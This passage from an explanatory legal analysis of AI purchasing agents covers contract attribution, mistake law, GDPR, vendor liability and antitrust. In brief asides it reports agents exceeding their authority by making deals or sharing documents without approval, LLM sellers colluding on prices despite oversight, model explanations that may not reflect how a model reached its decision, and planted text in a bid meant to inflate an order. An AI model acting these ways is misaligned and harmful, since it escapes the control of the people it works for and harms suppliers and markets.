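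The user is not always obvious when a vendor hosts the agent. UNCITRAL's guide lists factors to consider, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. For a purchasing agent, these usually point to the buying firm, which sets the agent's limits and receives the goods.

Attribution only identifies the person behind the act. Other rules decide who pays, and UNCITRAL offers one of them in Article 8, which countries may leave out. Applied to an award, it would stop a supplier from relying on the agent's action if two things are true:

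- the buying firm could not reasonably have expected the action, and
- the supplier knew, or should have known, that the firm did not expect it.

Article 8 covers programming errors, interference by outsiders, and strange results from a system working as designed. Because the firm has to satisfy both conditions, its own testing can count against it. If the agent sometimes added a zero to quantities during trials, the firm could reasonably have expected it to happen again, and Article 8 would not help the firm even if the supplier noticed the error. The firm would then have to rely on its country's ordinary law of mistake or fraud, which Article 8 does not change.

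### Whose knowledge counts

The law of mistake usually depends on what the other side knew. That test is awkward to apply when the other side was also a program, as in *Quoine v B2C2*, which the Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) decided by a majority.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. B2C2, a trading firm, had programmed its software to offer ether at about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market rate, whenever the exchange had too few orders to show a normal price. In April 2017 Quoine failed to update some of its systems, and the exchange ran short of orders. The exchange's software then wrongly flagged certain customers as unable to cover their loans and bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

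The majority held that the programs had made binding contracts. Under Singapore's common law, a party can escape a contract because of its own mistake only if the mistake was about a term of the contract and the other side actually knew of it. A separate, more flexible rule applies if the other side should have known of the mistake and also behaved unconscionably. Both programs were deterministic, meaning they always gave the same output for the same input, so the majority looked at the knowledge of the person who had programmed B2C2's software. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only somebody making a mistake would ever accept the price, and whether he was trying to exploit that.

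He was not, because the trial judge had found that he chose the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The majority also thought that Quoine's customers had wrongly assumed the exchange would work properly, which was a mistake about the circumstances rather than about a term such as the price.

The majority took into account anything that B2C2's programmer, or whoever was running the program, learned before the trade. A trader who discovers a counterparty's fault and leaves the software running to profit from it can therefore still lose the contract.

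Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. Any such trader would have seen a serious system failure, as B2C2 did the next morning. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote. He thought the majority left out the circumstances at the time of the trade, which courts normally treat as central. The majority replied that the parties had chosen to trade without a last look at the terms, and that a court should not add one.

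Mance's test seems to suit purchasing better. On a fast exchange, other people may make further trades based on a price within seconds, so they need it to stand. A supplier that receives a strange order for pumps can usually call the buyer to check. But firms that want certainty may prefer the majority's rule, since it gives them a strong incentive to check their own software.

The majority's approach is also hard to apply to language models. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose state of mind should count when a party contracts through an AI whose output can vary and no person is involved at the time. The engineers who trained the model know nothing about the pumps. The employee who wrote the supplier's instructions is a better candidate, but she may have written only that the software should accept profitable orders.

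### The $500,000 award

Suppose a firm wants 100 pumps and has a requisition for $50,000, which is the agent's spending limit. A supplier offers pumps at $500 each. The agent adds a zero and orders 1,000, for $500,000. The ordering system lets the order through because it checks only the requisition against the limit. The supplier confirms the order.

Agents sometimes exceed their authority. In Liu's tests, negotiating agents agreed to a deal or shared a protected document without the necessary approval in 2% to 23% of negotiations, depending on the model. Those were consumer disputes with no ordering system to block the agent, so a firm with good controls should see a lower rate.

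If the supplier had no reason to suspect a mistake, perhaps because the firm had bought 1,000 pumps from it last year, it can probably enforce the order. The agent's limit makes no difference if nobody told the supplier about it. The result would be similar for a human buyer, because a firm that puts someone in charge of purchasing generally cannot rely on a secret limit against suppliers who deal with her in good faith.

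A supplier that knew the limit is in a much weaker position, because it could not reasonably believe that the firm had authorised the agent to place this order unless something suggested that a manager had approved the excess. The firm could argue lack of authority, by analogy with human agents, or mistake. In a country with Article 8, the supplier's knowledge would satisfy one of the two conditions, but the firm would still have to show that it could not reasonably have expected the error.

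The supplier may also have noticed the error without knowing the limit. If the invitation asked for 100 pumps, an order for 1,000 should make a sales manager suspicious. American courts can release a party from a contract if it was mistaken about a basic assumption, the other side had reason to know of the mistake, and the mistaken party did not bear the risk. The supplier would argue that a firm bears that risk when it lets an agent act unsupervised.

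| What happened at the supplier | Can it probably enforce the order? |
|---|---|
| A manager confirmed the order with no reason to suspect a mistake | Yes |
| A manager knew that the agent's limit was $50,000 | No, unless someone seemed to have approved the excess |
| A manager knew that the firm wanted only 100 pumps | Probably not |
| Software confirmed the order overnight and nobody saw it | Yes on the majority's approach in *Quoine*, no on Mance's |
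| An employee planted text in the bid to inflate the order | No, and the firm may claim damages for fraud |

If software confirmed the order, the firm has one argument that Quoine's customers lacked, because the quantity is clearly a term of the contract. The supplier could answer that the firm had agreed to abide by whatever its agent ordered.

Even if the order stands, the firm may lose much less than the $450,000 price of the 900 extra pumps. Suppose each pump costs the supplier $400. If the firm cancels the extra pumps before the supplier has made or bought them, the supplier loses about $90,000 in profit, and a court would probably award close to that. If the firm instead takes delivery and resells the pumps at $350 each, it loses $135,000. If nobody else wants them, it could lose nearly the full $450,000. The firm should therefore act as soon as it finds the error. Waiting also carries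 a legal risk, because a court may treat paying the invoice or installing the pumps as acceptance of the order.

If the order does not stand, the firm can refuse the pumps, or return them and get its money back. Otherwise it has to try to recover its loss from someone else. It might have a claim against the vendor, discussed in the next section, or on an insurance policy, if the policy covers software mistakes. It will rarely recover much from an employee, who is unlikely to have $90,000 and may have had little to do with the error.

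### Agreeing the answer in advance

A firm and its regular suppliers can avoid much of this uncertainty by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains clauses for this purpose, drafted in a joint project of the European Law Institute and UNCITRAL. The institute had not yet approved the working draft of 28 May 2026.

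The basic clause assigns each party the legal effects of its own system's actions. The parties can add an exception for "unexpected outcomes", and the draft offers three definitions of the term: outcomes that fall outside limits written into the contract, outcomes that the parties could not reasonably have expected, or outcomes that depart from settings the user chose in accordance with the contract.

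For the pumps, the contractual limit is the clearest definition. If the framework agreement bars the agent from placing orders above $50,000, both sides can tell that a $500,000 order exceeds the limit without arguing about anyone's state of mind. A definition based on the user's settings is riskier for suppliers, who may be unable to see those settings.

Under one version of the exception, the order stands unless the firm promptly notifies the supplier that it rejects it. A supplier would have good reason to insist on this, because without a deadline the firm could wait to see whether the price of pumps rose before deciding whether to claim that its agent had made a mistake.

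Most other recent proposals concern consumers. The European Law Institute adopted model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts in 2025. In the United States, Senator Mark Warner released a draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026) describes it as a consumer protection measure that is also meant to increase competition between AI agents. For now, a dispute between two companies over pumps will depend mainly on their contract and on general contract law.

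### What a private firm owes the losers

A private firm normally owes losing bidders little beyond honesty and whatever it promised them, though it may promise more than it realises. Bidders for public contracts have the wider rights described earlier.

In *Blackpool and Fylde Aero Club v Blackpool Borough Council*, an English case of 1990, a flying club put its bid in the council's letterbox an hour before the deadline. Staff failed to empty the box on time, marked the bid as late and refused to consider it. The Court of Appeal held that the council, by inviting a few selected bidders and giving them a clear procedure, had promised to consider every bid that complied. The council was a public body, but the court relied on contract law, so a private firm that runs a similar competition could owe the same duty. The firm could breach that duty if its agent failed to open a PDF attachment, much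 as the council did when its staff failed to empty the letterbox.

Courts seldom force a private buyer to give the contract to a different bidder. They are more likely to award compensation, such as the cost of preparing the bid or the value of a lost chance. A bidder with a one-in-three chance of a contract that would have earned it $30,000 might get about $10,000. The buyer can reduce this risk by reserving the right in its invitation to reject any bid or cancel the competition.

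The firm may also have to compensate a bidder whose price the agent leaks. An agent that negotiates with several shortlisted suppliers has all their prices, and it might reveal one supplier's price to another to get a discount. If the firm promised to keep bids confidential, the supplier whose price was revealed could have a claim even if its bid would never have won.

### Article 22 and the sole trader

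Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. The right belongs to a "data subject", meaning a living person. A self-employed electrician who bids in her own name qualifies, so she may have a right that competing companies lack, even small ones. If she bids through her own one-woman company, she probably loses the protection too, because the decision then concerns the company.

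The distinction makes sense because the regulation is meant to protect people's control over information about themselves. It works less well as a rule for fair competition, since two bidders may lose because of the same error and only one of them can demand that a person look at it.

The electrician would have to show that losing the bid affected her significantly, which may be easy if the contract was worth half her annual income but hard if it was an afternoon's work. The decision must also have been "solely" automated, and having a person sign off on it doesn't necessarily exempt the firm. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender who received it drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, an agent's ranking of bids might count as an automated decision if the firm's managers nearly always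 accept it.

Article 22 has exceptions for decisions that are necessary to enter into a contract with the person, that she has explicitly agreed to, or that another law authorises. A firm might argue that it needed an automated award to choose a contractor. Even under the contract or consent exception, she can ask for human intervention, give her own account and contest the decision.

She can also demand an explanation. In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in a case about Dun & Bradstreet's Austrian business, in which a customer had been refused a phone contract of about €10 a month because of a poor automated credit assessment. The court held that she could ask for an explanation, in terms she could understand, of which of her data the company had used and how, and that handing over a complex formula would not be enough. A firm that uses a language model to mark bids could find this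 difficult, because the model's explanation may not match how it reached the mark.

Britain, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, relaxed the rule in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Firms there can make automated decisions about people more freely, but must still offer safeguards such as human intervention. A firm that buys across Europe may find it simplest to offer every losing bidder, company or individual, a human review on request.

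### Naming an owner

Someone inside the firm has to explain a faulty award, correct it and change the system if necessary. Most large companies already have a delegation schedule, a table that sets out which employees may commit the company, for what and up to what amount. The agent can have its own line in this table, naming the employee whose authority it uses.

That employee, the agent's owner, needs the power to lower the limit or switch the agent off without asking anyone. She also needs a deputy, because the agent will keep working while she is on holiday. She should not have to answer for everything, though. If another department maintains the ordering system that failed to check the $500,000 order, the head of that department should answer for that failure. The schedule can divide the work beforehand:

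| Decision or task | Who answers for it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agent's limits and categories | Head of purchasing |
| Blocking orders above the limit | Head of the ordering system |
| Testing a new version of the model | The agent's owner |
| Checking a sample of awards | Internal audit |
| Approving an escalated award | The manager who signs it |

Good records let the firm apply this table after a mistake. Besides the bids, scores and software version that an audit requires, the log should include the limits in force, any approval and a copy of the screen the approver saw.

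Logs can also weaken the firm's case. A record of ten earlier orders with extra zeros would make it hard for the firm to claim under Article 8 that nobody could have expected the eleventh. But without records, the firm could not show that the supplier had seen the error or that it had itself considered every bid, and nobody inside the firm would learn why the order was wrong.

### The moral crumple zone

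The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when a system they barely control fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. In both, public attention fell heavily on the operators' mistakes, although confusing instruments and automation had helped cause them.

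The person who approves an agent's awards could easily be blamed for a bad award that other people's decisions helped cause. An investigator would find her signature and the time in the record, but probably not that someone decided a year earlier that each approver would handle 200 awards a day, or that a designer left the losing bids off the screen. Her mistake may also seem obvious to her colleagues, because they are looking at one award and already know that it is wrong.

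Before anything goes wrong, a firm can test whether an approver could stop a bad award by having her reject a sound one. If her manager complains about the delay, the firm should not count on her to stop a bad award. The firm can also compare her workload with the time a proper check takes. At 200 awards in an eight-hour day, she has 2.4 minutes for each.

The named owner can also become a crumple zone, blamed for awards she had little power to control. This could happen if the vendor updates the model without telling her and only the finance director can change the spending limit. Naming her in the schedule would then make matters worse, because everyone else could assume that somebody was in charge.

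Elish's idea doesn't excuse every approver. A manager who had both bids, an hour to read them and a clear right to refuse is responsible if she signed without looking. Automation makes it tempting for the firm to blame her, but also for her to blame the software.

### Is anyone responsible?

Some philosophers think that there can be nobody to blame for what a machine does. Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" in 2004. He started from the common view that a person is responsible for a machine's behaviour only if she knows enough about it and has enough control over it. A machine that learns from experience may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user could have predicted or prevented. Matthias concluded that it can be unjust to hold either of them responsible, and nobody would suggest punishing the machine.

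In the pump case, the argument would be that the head of purchasing never chose to order 1,000 pumps, could not have predicted that the agent would, and was asleep when it did.

The usual reply is that she chose to delegate. She couldn't have predicted this particular order, but she knew that an agent might misread a number, and she could have limited the damage by having the ordering system check the final amount. People often answer for risks whose details they could not foresee, as when a man leaves a dog loose near a school without knowing which child it will bite. The majority in *Quoine* reasoned similarly that what matters is whether programmers anticipated the type of mistake.

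This reply is convincing for most purchasing errors, such as wrong quantities, missed attachments and confusion between monthly and annual prices, which all happened long before AI. It is weaker when a firm has done everything anyone could reasonably ask. Suppose the firm tested the agent on thousands of old competitions, set a low limit and checked the awards every week, but the agent still made a bizarre award that no expert had thought possible. It would be harsh to call the head of purchasing negligent.

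But she can remain answerable without being blameworthy. She can explain why the firm delegated the decision, compensate anyone with a claim, and change the system to prevent the same error. The firm would owe the same if a careful employee had a stroke and signed the wrong order. People who think there is a responsibility gap might object that this replaces moral responsibility with administration. That is a serious objection when an autonomous weapon kills someone, because relatives may want someone to deserve punishment. But a supplier or a losing bidder mostly wants payment, an explanation or a second look at its bid, and the firm can provide all of these without finding someone to blame.

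When nobody in a company answers for an award, the more common reason is that many people had a small part in the decision and each can blame the others. This would be a problem even if the software were perfectly predictable, and the firm can largely solve it by giving one person enough control to deserve the responsibility. If nobody is willing to answer for an agent with a $50,000 limit, the firm should try a lower limit.

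## What software vendors owe buyers and bidders

A buying firm is accountable to its suppliers for the awards its agent makes, but it usually did not write the software and can't inspect the model inside it. The vendor is better able to inspect the model, and it also chooses the default settings. Because the vendor sells the same product to many firms, one mistake it makes can spoil thousands of awards.

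Selling to many firms also gives the vendor a better chance of finding faults. Suppose an agent mistakes a monthly price for the total in one bid out of 100. A customer that receives 300 bids a year will have about three of these errors and may attribute them to chance. Across 200 such customers there will be about 600 a year, enough for the vendor to recognise a fault if it collects their reports.

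Vendors usually reply that the customer configures the system and makes the decisions. This is partly right, since only the customer knows which suppliers it could not do without. But some vendors advertise software that makes decisions itself. A Pactum executive told Procurement Magazine (2025) that "an agent must have authority and autonomy". Herle's article on Pactum's website, *Understanding Agentic AI in Procurement*, describes agents that make complex decisions "with the authority to strike the deal for you". Pactum (2026) also tells buyers they can negotiate themselves if they prefer. Still, a vendor that advertises authority to close deals has a weak case if it later argues that its software only advised.

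The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is a professional body for computer scientists. Its Code of Ethics (2018) asks developers to disclose a system's capabilities, limitations and potential problems to the appropriate parties, and to be open about conflicts of interest. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its developers should reassess them often, "or it should not be deployed". The code covers everyone a system affects, including bidders who have no contract with the vendor. But it binds ACM's members, not their employers, so an engineer could cite it if a manager asked her to hide an error rate, but a losing bidder could not sue under it.

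### Savings claims and error rates

A buyer choosing an award agent mostly has to rely on the vendor to learn how well it works. Pactum's *Indirect procurement Run autonomously* advertises average savings of 11% on purchases with competing suppliers and 5.2% on those with only one. Pactum's *Meet the Team Behind the AI Agents Redefining Enterprise Negotiation* gives 3% to 10%, and Herle gives 2% to 30%, a range that almost any result would fit. None of the three explains how Pactum estimated what customers would otherwise have paid.

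Most of a claimed saving can come from that estimate. In the earlier example of five quotes spread between $90,000 and $110,000, an agent that took the lowest would pay 6.7% less than the average quote without negotiating. An average saving can also leave out failed negotiations. If an 11% saving covered only the negotiations that ended in a deal, and half of them failed, the saving across all the contracts would be about 5.5%, assuming they were of similar size. An honest vendor would give the baseline, the number of negotiations and the share that failed.

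The law already requires vendors to be honest when they advertise to businesses. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive advertising, including advertising aimed at businesses, and an EU directive protects businesses against misleading advertising. In 2025 the FTC took action against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, tests on general writing had found it 53% accurate. Vendors can reply that results depend on what the customer buys, and Pactum's *Estimate your ROI with AI negotiation* warns that its figures are no "guarantee, or commitment of actual savings". That warning is fair for a calculator that uses only a firm's spending, region and industry. It would be a poor defence of a false average, because an average describes results the vendor already has.

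Pactum's pages also give no error rate for choosing between bidders. Because a rate measured on cardboard boxes might mislead a hospital buying scanners, a vendor could publish separate results for several kinds of purchase, along with the model version and how it judged the right answer. No general American or European law requires vendors to publish this for ordinary company purchasing.

Oracle's contracts make independent performance figures harder to get. The Bahamas edition of Oracle's standard cloud agreement (2023) forbids customers from running or disclosing benchmark tests unless the service specifications allow them, and it requires Oracle's written approval for other performance tests. Oracle's *Terms and Conditions* (2024) for British public-sector customers contain a similar restriction. Lawyers call a ban on publishing such results a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a computer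 scientist whose benchmarks in the 1980s showed Oracle's database performing poorly.

A customer that reran 1,000 old competitions to measure its agent's error rate might therefore breach the contract, depending on what counts as a performance test. Oracle has good reason to restrict some tests, since flooding the service with requests could slow it for everyone, but this hardly applies to a purchasing department checking whether the agent chose the right supplier. A customer should get written permission for such checks before it signs the contract.

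### Approvals, logs and updates

Vendors should ship award agents with approval switched on, mainly because busy customers tend to keep the settings they receive. Oracle leaves approval to the customer's settings, and neither the United States nor the EU has a general rule against this for company purchasing.

The vendors' reply is strongest here, because the customer knows which purchases matter and a hurried approval may catch very little. But if approval is on by default, a customer can still turn it off. Doing so takes a minute and a deliberate choice, and the system can record who made it. That keeps an agent from awarding contracts alone just because nobody noticed the setting.

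A customer also needs logs that it can use after a dispute begins. Pactum promises its customers a full view of each negotiation, but that view is of limited use if they can read it only in Pactum's software, or only while they keep paying.

Under Oracle's agreement, a departing customer can retrieve its content for a set period. Oracle then deletes whatever remains unless the law requires otherwise. American sellers generally have four years to sue over a sale of goods, so a firm that switches software without exporting its award records could lose them while suppliers can still sue.

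Oracle may update its services during the contract as long as it does not "materially reduce" their performance, functionality, security or availability. A new AI model could meet that condition and still choose different winners. If the old and new versions each choose wrongly in 5% of competitions, for unrelated reasons, they will disagree in almost 10% of them. The clause on updates does not itself require Oracle to warn the customer first.

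Vendors can't promise to keep every model forever, because they have to fix security faults quickly and many of them rent their models from another company that may withdraw an old version. They could still give customers 30 days' notice before replacing the model that scores bids, so that customers have time to test the new one. Models from the same provider can differ considerably, so a customer has good reason to insist on this notice even if the vendor calls the new version an improvement.

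### Who pays when the software is wrong

Contracts for AI agents usually leave the customer with the loss. According to Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026), suppliers typically provide the software "as is" and disclaim responsibility for its accuracy and fitness for purpose. Many also tell customers not to rely on the output. The law firm warns that even a customer that configured the agent correctly may bear all the liability. This weakens the case of vendors who say customers are responsible because they choose the settings.

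Oracle's terms are somewhat better than "as is". Oracle promises to provide its services with reasonable care and largely as its specifications describe, but not that they will be free of errors. If it breaks that promise, the customer can only have the fault corrected or, if Oracle can't reasonably correct it, leave and recover its prepaid fees. The agreement also excludes liability for lost profits and indirect losses, and caps Oracle's total liability at the fees the customer paid for the product over the previous 12 months.

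Suppose a firm pays a vendor $200,000 a year, and an error in the vendor's software makes 200 of the firm's small awards wrong, costing it $400,000. The liability cap alone would limit the firm's recovery to $200,000. The firm might recover very little of that, because the contract limits the remedy to repair or a refund.

Smaller vendors use similar terms. SLOI AI's *Terms of Service*, for a negotiating platform used by both buyers and suppliers, cap the company's liability to each party at the fees that party paid over 12 months. A supplier that used the platform for free might therefore be unable to claim anything. SLOI AI also excludes liability for any loss from a sanctions decision made by its compliance engine, although the customer presumably relies on the engine to get these decisions right. Suppeco's *Terms and Conditions* (2026), for supplier-management software, make customers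 responsible for checking the accuracy of any information they use from the service.

Vendors have a decent argument for capping their liability. A vendor may charge a few thousand dollars for software that awards contracts worth millions, and if it had to insure them all, careful customers would pay for the mistakes of careless ones. Customers can also limit their own losses by setting spending limits, which the vendor can't sensibly set for them. But they can do little about a fault in the code they all share. A fairer contract could keep the ordinary cap for errors in the customer's settings and set a higher one for faults that the vendor should have found in testing.

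Business Law Today (2024) recommends that firms spending heavily on AI systems negotiate over warranties, indemnities, bias and the vendor's liability. A small firm buying a standard subscription will rarely have that chance. Courts generally enforce liability caps in contracts between businesses, though English law requires many limits in standard terms to be reasonable, and a vendor normally cannot use a cap to escape liability for its own fraud.

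The EU's new Product Liability Directive offers buyers and bidders limited help. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. However, only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data. The directive excludes property and data used exclusively for professional purposes. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that go on the market after that date.

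A company that loses a bid because an agent overlooked its safety certificate therefore has no claim under the directive. A self-employed electrician is a natural person, but the directive doesn't cover her lost profit. She might have a claim if the agent bought a defective heater that burned down her house, though she would probably sue the heater's maker.

### Fees tied to savings

A vendor's fees can give it a reason to prefer a different winner from the one its customer would choose. Kahn reported that in 2021 one of Pactum's pricing plans charged an annual licence fee of $120,000 plus 25% of the first year's gains, with the fee deducted from that share. Pactum therefore earned more than the licence fee only if first-year gains exceeded $480,000.

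Above that point, each dollar of first-year savings earned Pactum 25 cents, and later savings earned it nothing. Suppose a customer now pays $100,000 a year and has two offers for the next three years:

| Offer | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total | Vendor's 25% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | $90,000 | $105,000 | $110,000 | $305,000 | $2,500 |
| Y | $97,000 | $97,000 | $97,000 | $291,000 | $750 |

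The vendor earns more than three times as much from X, although X costs the customer $14,000 more. The share also rewards a low price over a better warranty, because a warranty rarely shows up as a first-year saving.

Pactum's other plan in 2021 charged a fee for each successful negotiation, which gives a vendor a reason to close deals the customer should refuse. Nobody has shown that Pactum's software favoured such deals, and its pricing may have changed since. A flat subscription would avoid both conflicts. A customer that prefers to pay by results could measure the savings itself over the whole contract and account for quality.

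A vendor that serves both sides has a different conflict. If SLOI AI learns through its platform that a buyer would pay up to $110,000 for a job and the supplier would accept $80,000, whoever designs the bargaining software can influence how they split the $30,000 difference. If buyers pay higher fees than suppliers, the vendor has a reason to favour them. Large vendors may have a milder version of the problem, since a company that buys through their software may also sell to another company that uses it.

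Under agency law, an estate agent who acts for both the buyer and the seller of a house generally needs the informed consent of both. A software vendor may not legally be anyone's agent, but it could follow the same practice by telling both sides whom it serves and who pays it. It should also store each side's limits where the other side's agent can't read them.

### What bidders can expect

Bidders have less protection than buyers because they usually have no contract with the vendor. The clearest duty towards them comes from Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. A company that provides an AI system meant to interact directly with people must design it so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The vendor can't excuse a breach by saying that its customer should have told them. For a large company, fines can reach €15 million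 or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Pactum's bot seems to be covered when it bargains with a supplier's sales staff in the EU. Procurement Magazine's *How Pactum AI Is Rewiring Procurement Negotiations* (2025) describes its "human-like chat interface", and Pactum compares the experience to chatting with a person. Neither description shows that Pactum hides the fact that the bot is a machine, and the Walmart suppliers who compared it with human negotiators evidently knew. But the more natural a chat feels, the less a vendor can assume that people will realize they are talking to a machine. Telling them so in a plain sentence at the start of the chat would remove the doubt.

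The duty does not cover an agent that reads the bids, scores them and picks a winner without ever talking to a bidder, because that agent does not interact with anyone directly. A supplier could lose every bid for a year, and Article 50 would not require anyone to tell it that software had made the decisions. The Act places heavier duties, including human oversight and record-keeping, on makers of "high-risk" systems, but ordinary company purchasing is not on the list of high-risk uses. The list does cover the recruitment and selection of individuals, under a heading that mentions access to self-employment, so a tool that picks freelance workers might fall within it even if the customer calls the process a tender.

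Vendors make generous claims about equal treatment. Pactum promises to judge every supplier by the same criteria, but it could still use different tactics with different suppliers. On its company page, it advertises "personalized strategies" based on historical data.

Pactum also assures suppliers that negotiating with AI does not mean worse terms. This is hard to reconcile with an average saving of 11% for buyers in competitive purchases. Some of that saving may come from trades that help both sides, such as a lower price for a longer contract, but a supplier that only cuts its price gets worse terms. Private buyers are mostly free to treat bidders differently, but a vendor that promises equal treatment could at least publish the results of the name-swapping test described earlier.

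A bidder who believes the agent has made a mistake needs to reach somebody who can correct it. Pactum's agents hand a negotiation to a buyer when it calls for human judgement, but the agent may not detect that need, so bidders should also be able to request a person themselves. The vendor can build a button for these requests, but only the buyer can make sure that somebody answers them.

The vendor's own privacy notice may be of little help to bidders. Pactum's *Privacy Policy* (2025) rules out automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects unless a person reviews them, but it does not apply to personal data that Pactum handles on a client's behalf. The client is responsible for informing the people whose data this is, so a sole trader would have to look for the buyer's privacy notice.

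### Mobley v. Workday

An American hiring case has tested whether people rejected by software can sue its maker. Workday sells personnel software that screens job applicants. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used it, and all of them rejected him. He said one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday, not the employers, alleging that its tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

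The court had to decide whether employment law covered a company like Workday. Proskauer's *Job Applicants Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss* reports that the court first dismissed the complaint in January 2024 because Mobley had not shown that Workday was an employment agency. He then argued that Workday was the employers' agent. In July 2024 the judge granted part of Workday's motion but allowed that theory to proceed (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, 2024).

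In *Mobley v. Workday*, Mobley alleged that Workday's customers let its tools reject applicants. Federal discrimination statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review* (2024) quotes the judge's reasoning that employers cannot escape liability by delegating a traditional function such as hiring to someone else. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules that Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* explains that she also relied on a 1984 appeal decision, under which an agent may itself be liable if an employer has delegated such functions to it. The agent here is the company Workday, so the ruling doesn't conflict with the view that a program cannot be an agent.

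The judge distinguished software that mechanically applies an employer's criteria from software that takes part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. Workday argues that its tools only evaluate qualifications and that the employer chooses. In *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, Montgomery (2026) objects that reviewers see a recommendation only after the system has formed it. She argues that they could in principle reject it, but the process is built for speed. She compares Workday's defence with Air Canada's claim that its chatbot was responsible for itself. Both arguments would let the company avoid paying by shifting responsibility, to a person in Workday's case and to the software in Air Canada's.

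The hiring bias lawsuit against Workday is still undecided. On 22 June 2026, the judge largely refused to dismiss an amended version, though she removed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds, according to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026). Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* reports that applicants from outside California may use California's employment law because they allege the screening decisions came from Workday's operations there. None of these rulings found that the software was biased, and Workday denies discriminating and says its technology looks only at job qualifications.

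Mobley's argument would apply only partly to bids. Rejecting bidders is traditionally a buyer's function, just as rejecting applicants is an employer's, and an agent that scores bids with a language model is more like Workday's tools, as alleged, than a fixed price rule is. But the court was interpreting employment statutes, and a company bidding to supply pumps is not a job applicant.

In the United States, a bidder who suspects racial discrimination would have to use a different law, Section 1981, which dates from 1866 and guarantees everyone the same right to make contracts regardless of race. It covers private purchasing. The bidder must show that the discrimination was intentional and that, but for race, it would have won or at least had a fair chance. A job applicant can sometimes win an employment case without proving intent, by showing that a neutral-looking test shuts out one group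 without good reason. Section 1981 would probably not help minority-owned firms if an award agent marked them down because it favoured long trading histories and nobody intended that result.

Most losing bidders have no discrimination claim. If an agent overlooked a certificate on page 40 and disqualified the bidder as a result, the bidder would have no claim against the vendor under *Mobley*. The bidder would have to complain to the buyer, relying on whatever the invitation to bid had promised.

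### When competitors share a tool

Software sold to two competing firms can be harmless, but it becomes a problem if it uses one firm's confidential prices to advise the other. The leading example is RealPage, whose software recommends rents to American landlords.

The US Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024, alleging that competing landlords gave its software private data about their rents and leases, and that the software used this data to recommend rents to each of them. Landlords could set the software to accept recommendations automatically, while staff who wanted to reject one had to give reasons. The department argued that this weakened competition even though each landlord dealt only with RealPage.

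RealPage agreed to settle in November 2025 without a fine or an admission of wrongdoing, which left open whether its software had broken the law. Under the proposed terms, the software could not use competitors' current private data to recommend rents, and RealPage could train its models on competitors' private data only if it was at least 12 months old. A monitor would check compliance. More than two dozen landlords had separately agreed to pay over $141 million to settle claims by renters.

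Purchasing software could produce the same problem among buyers. Suppose three rival hospitals buy gloves from one supplier at $7.00, $7.40 and $7.80 a box. If their shared agent tells all of them that the supplier has accepted $7.00, each will press for that price. American antitrust law also protects sellers from agreements among buyers. In 1948 the Supreme Court allowed a sugar beet grower to sue refiners that had agreed on the price they would pay for beets. Small buyers can often legally buy together, but a group that makes up most of a supplier's market has much more power to force prices down.

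Pactum says its agents use benchmarks and historical negotiation outcomes alongside a customer's own data. It doesn't specify whether those outcomes include other customers' deals, and a buyer should ask. Oracle promises in its agreement to keep a customer's content confidential. A vendor that followed the RealPage terms could learn from old awards but would keep one buyer's current quotes away from its rivals.

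Using the same software is not by itself an illegal agreement. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a case against Las Vegas hotels that used the same pricing software. The guests who sued did not claim on appeal that the hotels had agreed with each other or shared confidential information through the software. California has since made it unlawful to use or distribute a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. Because the law covers distribution, it can apply to the vendor as well as its customers.

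### Agents that learn to keep prices high

Bidders' agents may also keep prices high without sharing data or agreeing to anything. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) calls this tacit collusion and notes that competition law may not cover it, because the law targets agreements between people. High prices alone don't prove collusion, which depends on how the agents would react if one cut its price. Two agents that are bad at competing can produce the same prices as two that would punish a price cut.

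*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) tested language models in a market where buyers and sellers both post offers. The selling agents colluded more when they could message each other, and GPT-4.1 colluded more than Claude-3.7-Sonnet. Regulatory oversight reduced collusion, but agents under urgent pressure could still keep their prices coordinated. Sellers that colluded more often earned less in total, perhaps because they missed sales. The auctions were short and involved only those two models, both now old, so the results show that agents can collude but not how often today's bidders would.

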